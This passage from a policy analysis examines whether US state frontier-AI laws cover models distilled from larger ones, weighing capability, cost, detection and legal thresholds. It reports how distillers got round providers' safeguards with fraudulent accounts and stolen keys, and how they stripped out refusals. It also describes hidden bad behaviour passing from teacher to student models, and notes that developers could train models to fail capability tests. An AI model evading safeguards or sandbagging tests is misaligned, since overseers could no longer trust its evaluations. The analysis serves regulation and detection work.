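Whether any state can go further depends partly on the federal government. Trump's December 2025 order directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers onerous. The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January, and the law firm Alston & Bird thought it was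 likely to challenge the New York and California laws.

An executive order does not cancel a state statute. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and Cooley pointed out that both states' laws would stand until Congress or the courts acted. The order's suggested grounds for a lawsuit include free speech, on the theory that forced disclosure is compelled speech, and the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. MultiState suggests that New York's law could be easier to defend against the commerce argument because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating in the state. SB 53 has no such restriction.

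The first version of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would probably have blocked a revived distillation clause and many of the rules the New York office might write. Its sponsors were still revising the bill in early December. Representative Trahan's November outline would spare state laws that are more protective, and New York could argue that covering distilled models meets that test. The federal definition would still start at 10^26 operations.

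## How well these legal tests catch capable distilled models

No American frontier law currently covers a model because of the model it was distilled from. How much this leaves out depends on how capable distilled models are, what they cost, and whether anyone can prove which model they were distilled from. Researchers have measured all three, mostly on small models. The companies that own the largest teacher models have made strong claims but given little data to support them.

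### How close students come to their teachers

DeepSeek trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 8 billion weights, on solutions from its own much larger model, R1-0528. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that the distilled model scored 86 percent on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Qwen3-8B did far worse before the distillation. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion weights, scored 85.7 percent, which amounts to a tie because the competition has 30 questions a year and each is worth more than three points.

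The paper also reports that the larger model took nearly 60,000 times as much computation to train as the student, but this ratio is misleading. Training an 8-billion-weight model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and 60,000 times that is 2.9 × 10^28, far more than any developer is known to have used. The ratio must therefore count only the distillation run and leave out the pre-training of Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion of its weights on each token, so if Alibaba pre-trained both models on the same amount of text, the real ratio is closer to three. The student took much more computation than the paper's ratio implies, but its total is still only around half a percent of the 10^26 threshold.

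Old competition problems are also a risky test, because a model may have seen them in training. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines this for DeepSeek's earlier R1-Distill models on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. When other researchers had given Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base of one of these models, the first 60 percent of each problem, it completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, which suggests that it had memorised them. The distilled models almost never did this (0.2 to 3.4 percent). They may still have kept the benefit of seeing the problems, because later training can hide verbatim recall without removing the advantage, though according to the paper nobody has shown this for distillation. A regulator who tested a distilled model on public problems could therefore overrate it, and a check for leaked problems might miss this.

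Distilled models gain less in factual knowledge than in reasoning. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports a trade-off between the two as distillation from teachers with 7 and 13 billion parameters was made stronger. In one variation with the smaller teacher, giving every token equal weight lowered the average reasoning score by 5.4 points and raised factual recall by about 1 point.

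A student model with that profile might have fallen outside New York's clause, which required broadly similar capabilities. But a user can make up for some of the facts it lacks by connecting it to a search engine.

Distillation also compares well with other ways of improving a small model. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared student models trained on worked reasoning with students given ordinary instruction fine-tuning, at equal computing budgets. The reasoning students offered the best trade-offs between performance and computation at 7 billion weights, and a check at 14 billion gave the same result. The researchers add that reinforcement learning at these sizes usually does worse than distillation and takes much more computation. They tested no models above 14 billion weights, and the smaller models that frontier laboratories sell may be many times that size.

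Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made a more modest claim in an April 2026 memorandum. He wrote that foreign distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He added that their products can appear to perform comparably on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International. Toner had told the Senate a day earlier that nobody can steal a whole model by distillation. She said it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, most often by supplying training data.

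### Evidence on dangerous abilities

The laws are about weapons and cyberattacks, and maths scores are weak evidence of a model's ability to help with either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes the most direct claim about these dangers. Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking, even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to the distilled model picking up general reasoning ability, which applies across subjects.

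If that is right, a legislature couldn't protect the public by restricting what teacher models write about chemistry or viruses, and a student model's training data would be a poor guide to its risks. But Anthropic published no test scores, student sizes or numbers of exchanges for this research, and it has a commercial interest in presenting its rivals' distillation as a danger. The finding also seems slightly at odds with the weak transfer of facts, since work in biology depends heavily on knowing them. Both could be true if the base model already knows the biology and distillation teaches it to reason about it.

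A convincing test would give the same biology and hacking problems to the teacher, the student and an undistilled model of the student's size, with and without search tools. Anthropic's report doesn't include this comparison.

The Chinese company Zhipu apparently set out to teach a model a dangerous skill. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu built hacking exercises and had leading American models solve them. Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and its staff switched to models whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. This is one company's account of a competitor, but it suggests that a teacher model's safeguards can limit what a student model learns, at least when the teacher's developer runs it on its own servers.

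### What a distillation run costs

DeepSeek reported a now-famous training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation of American models. The advisory calls the figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). SecureWorld notes that the agencies based their criticism on DeepSeek's own numbers and offered no independent accounting.

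New York's clause would have counted only the cost of the final training run, which is the method the agencies object to. By that measure, V3 was 12 percent above the $5 million threshold, and the same run would have fallen below it if chips had been 11 percent cheaper. A fine-tune on the scale of the whole V3 run would have fallen well below SB 1047's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

At $2 per chip-hour, $5.6 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations, 4 percent of the 10^26 threshold. DeepSeek's R1 models build on V3, so they were almost certainly well below the threshold too. The 8-billion-weight student that tied on the maths competition was therefore outside New York's clause whatever its training cost, because its teacher was not a frontier model.

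In a small experiment reported in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers had a teacher model continue 40,000 short passages for 512 tokens each, then trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the results in three passes. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took 3 × 10^18 operations, or about $4 of computing. The student was only 2.4 to 3.1 percent less accurate than its teacher, but it was already a capable model before the experiment, so the $4 didn't pay for most of its ability.

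These sums exclude the price of the teacher's answers. Anthropic has published counts of the exchanges (each a request and its answer) that it attributes to rival laboratories, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and then in the September report. The next table converts some of these counts into dollar amounts. It assumes that each exchange yields 2,000 tokens, that the buyer pays $25 per million tokens, and that the buyer trains a 50-billion-weight student on all the exchanges once.

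| Laboratory and period, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Buying the answers | Training on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before late February 2026 | 150,000 | $7,500 | $125 |
| Moonshot, before late February 2026 | 3.4 million | $170,000 | $2,800 |
| MiniMax, before late February 2026 | 13 million | $650,000 | $10,800 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | $7.6 million | $126,000 |

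On these assumptions the answers cost 60 times as much as the training. Only the Alibaba campaign passes $5 million, and only under a law that counts purchases, which New York's did not. Google's example was smaller than any of these. It involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, which would cost about $5,000 at the same price.

The real bills were probably lower. SecureWorld reports that Chinese entities use resellers who sell access to American models for a fraction of the official price. Anthropic says that such services open accounts with stolen credit cards and use keys stolen from legitimate customers. A company that steals its training data is therefore more likely to stay below a cost floor than one that pays for it, because it has spent less.

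### Refusals and hidden traits

A commercial model refuses dangerous requests partly because of its weights and partly because separate software on the company's servers screens requests. A student model does not receive that software. It could learn to refuse if its training examples contained refusals, but a developer who wants useful answers has a strong reason to remove those examples.

In February Anthropic said that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely" to keep their teacher's safeguards, and in September it said without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. It gave no refusal rates for any student model either time, though the claim is plausible for the reasons above. Kratsios adds in his memo that distillers can deliberately strip out safety measures.

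The student's developer also chooses which behaviour to teach. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. The student could then have the teacher's skills but follow different rules. A law that let the teacher's safety report cover its students would rely on tests of safeguards that the students may not have.

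A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that nobody chose to pass on. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the lists came to prefer owls too, although the numbers never mentioned them. Teachers trained to behave badly also passed on some of that behavior, and nobody reading the training data would have found the problem. The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same base model or a very similar one, so it is a bigger worry for a laboratory that trains one version of a model on another version's answers than for an outside rival.

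### Proving which model taught which

A lineage test like New York's needs proof of lineage. The best proof would be the developer's own training records, but the clause did not require developers to keep them. Researchers are working on ways to find evidence of distillation in the student model itself.

One way to detect distillation is to watermark the teacher model's text. As the teacher generates text, its software favours certain words, chosen with a secret key, by too little for a reader to notice. A student model trained on enough of this text also favours those words, and anyone with the key can test for this.

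In *TextSeal* (2026), a teacher model wrote 5,000 worked solutions with each kind of watermark, and the researchers trained 3-billion-weight students on the ones that passed a quality filter. The students improved by 10 to 15 percent on a test of grade-school maths, and the researchers detected all three watermarks in them. The strongest result had a p-value of 3.7 × 10^-110, which is the probability that a model with no link to the teacher would match the pattern this well by chance. This is very strong evidence, but the test needs access to the student model, which outsiders have only if its weights are open.

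Other methods need only the text that a student produces. The watermark in *WoE Wrote It?* also survived distillation. The researchers wrongly flagged students of an unmarked teacher slightly more often than their 1 percent target, and they recommend using such control students to set the threshold. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested 100 keys on models not distilled from the protected teacher and found that the false accusation rate matched the chosen threshold.

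Even a well-calibrated test wrongly flags many developers if a regulator uses it widely. Suppose a state screens 200 models, 10 of them distilled from the protected teacher, and the test catches all 10. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it also flags 9 or 10 of the other 190, so about half the flagged models are innocent. At 1 percent, it wrongly flags about two. A state could use a test like that to decide whose records to demand, but it would want more evidence before fining anyone.

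If the teacher's text was never watermarked, auditors need a different test. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train two sets of "shadow" models, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other only on correct answers. They then measure which set a suspect more closely resembles when predicting the teacher's reasoning. With a 7-billion-weight teacher and 3-billion-weight suspects, the test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which means accepting a 2 percent risk of accusing an independent model. They call the study preliminary. For a large commercial student, the auditor would have to train many models of about that size, which could cost more than the distillation did.

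*Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, had proposed a similar experiment. Its judgment that DeepSeek probably used distillation was based on the company's incentives and the methods available to it, not on such a test.

*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) addresses the narrower question of whether particular examples were used to train a student model. Given one example that was used and one that wasn't, its method picks the right one about 86 percent of the time on one dataset. Older methods scored 44 to 47 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. On ordinary pre-training data, the new method scored only 42 percent. An investigator could combine many examples to build a stronger case, but would first need to know which examples to check.

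Most of this research is meant to protect the teacher's owner. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), for instance, presents detection as a way for model owners to enforce licences. The owner holds the secret key, the teacher and the access logs, so a state trying to prove a model's lineage would usually depend on a competitor of the accused company.

Distillation chains can also get long. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude. If both claims are right, Inkling may have learned indirectly from Claude without its developer intending it. New York's clause covered only the first generation of distilled models,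 so this indirect link would not have brought Inkling under it.

### When the teacher's owner did not agree

New York's sponsor had an unauthorised distiller in mind when he defended the clause, and 2026 brought many more accusations of unauthorised distillation. In a memo on 12 February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to a Reuters report in The News. OpenAI also described "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

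Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and request data in its access records. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence can show who asked the questions but not, by itself, how the answers affected the finished model, although in MiniMax's case the timing also matched the company's public product plans.

By September Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories in China, and some of the routes it described would leave few traces in its logs. It said SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so Anthropic could see only ordinary users of an intermediary. It also said Moonshot passed requests to Claude from customers who believed they were using Moonshot's model, almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and kept at least some of the answers for training.

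Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China rejects the allegations as unfounded and says distillation is common across the industry. The article adds that the technique itself isn't illegal. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies named in the government's advisory answered requests for comment.

People on the American side disagree about how much distillation has mattered. The advisory calls it "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they have kept up, and warns against assuming that Chinese advances rest only on theft. One small piece of evidence is that ByteDance's founder reportedly barred his researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026),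 in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

A student model is equally dangerous whether or not the teacher's owner consented to the distillation, so a safety law can ignore consent. But consent affects who can comply with a lineage test. The teacher's owner can estimate what a student might learn and try to block large-scale extraction, but it can't report on students it has never heard of. The student's developer knows the lineage but has strong reasons to hide it, because admitting it in a safety report would also mean admitting a breach of contract, and possibly fraud. New York's clause would therefore have worked best where a company distils openly, which mostly means distilling its own models.

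Asking the teacher model's owner to police distillation has drawbacks too. Toner points out that many ways of restricting distillation would also flag legitimate customers. The advisory recommends that companies quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect, and The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know.

### Testing what the model can do

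A capability threshold would apply a law to any model that passes certain tests, whatever its size, price or origin. California's yearly review could recommend one. The maths result supports such a threshold, because size poorly predicted the 8-billion-weight student's score. The threshold would also work for unauthorised distillation, since nobody would need to prove a link to the teacher.

Capability tests have practical problems. They come too late to trigger any duties before training, and leaked test questions inflate the scores. A developer who wanted to stay outside the law could train the model to fail, or test it without the search tools its users will have. Somebody would also have to test a very large number of small models to find the few capable ones.

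Heim and Koessler suggest using computation as a first filter. This is sensible for models trained from scratch, but a filter set at 10^26 operations excludes distilled students from closer review. A lower filter would help, since the 8-billion-weight maths student, counting its pre-training, took several times the 10^23 operations the European Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model. Among the laws compared here, the Commission's power to designate such models as systemic risks comes closest to a capability threshold, but the Commission has to notice the model first.

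Toner recommends that companies disclose the results of capability tests to the public, to the government or to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. She argues that this information overlaps little with trade secrets. An auditor could compare the results for a laboratory's flagship and smaller models to tell how much ability had passed between them, without needing a legal definition of distillation. This would not help with companies that have no duty to disclose.

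### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that frontier rules should apply to companies, such as those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development. In their view, the risks come from everything a leading developer does, including its use of unreleased models, and thresholds for individual models go out of date as training methods change. The July 2025 text of SB 53 partly took this approach, as does New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0.

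A company test works well when a laboratory distils its own flagship model, a case the July text would have covered. But the test can also burden harmless products, such as the same laboratory's translation model, unless the law lets the company leave them out and explain why.

The stronger objection is that a small company can distil a strong teacher and stay outside the law. Defenders of company tests can reply that legislators want to spare small companies, and that few of them could produce a catastrophic model. That reply was more convincing when capable models cost $100 million. In the table above, training a student on the answers from the largest campaign cost $126,000, although the student's base model and the answers cost much more to produce.

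Of the accused laboratories, Alibaba and Xiaomi have revenues far above $500 million, so a law with only a company-level test would cover them if their models were available in the state. A younger laboratory like Moonshot might fall below a revenue threshold but meet one based on spending.

### Counting the teacher's computation

A law can also keep a single numerical threshold by adding some of the teacher's computation to the student's. The simplest version, which the European Commission generally uses for data that isn't public, counts the operations the teacher used to write the training data. This can push a developer who is near the threshold over it, but it makes little difference to a small student. Suppose a trillion-weight teacher wrote all the tokens in the Alibaba example, about 300 billion, and a 50-billion-weight student trained on them after its own pre-training.

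| What the law counts | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Also the teacher's writing | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Also the teacher's own training | 1.24 × 10^26 | 124% |

Only the last row brings the student under the law, and it would also cover a student trained on a single page of the teacher's answers. It also requires a number that a company using a paid interface doesn't have.

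*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) helps to explain why it is unsatisfying to count either none or all of a teacher's training compute toward a student's total. The paper found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a compute limit that depends on the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer who had to build a teacher for just one student would do better to train the student directly. Leaving out the teacher's compute therefore omits something the student's efficiency depends on, while counting all of it toward one student ignores the teacher's other uses.

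As a compromise, a legislature could count part of the teacher's training compute toward each student, in proportion to the share of the teacher's text the student used. If the teacher generates 10^15 tokens for all its users over its working life, the student in the table used about 0.03 percent of them. That would add 3.6 × 10^22 operations, too few to change the student's total noticeably. To cover small students, the count would have to include most or all of the teacher's training compute. The teacher's size would then decide nearly every case, making the rule in effect a lineage test, with the same problems of proof.
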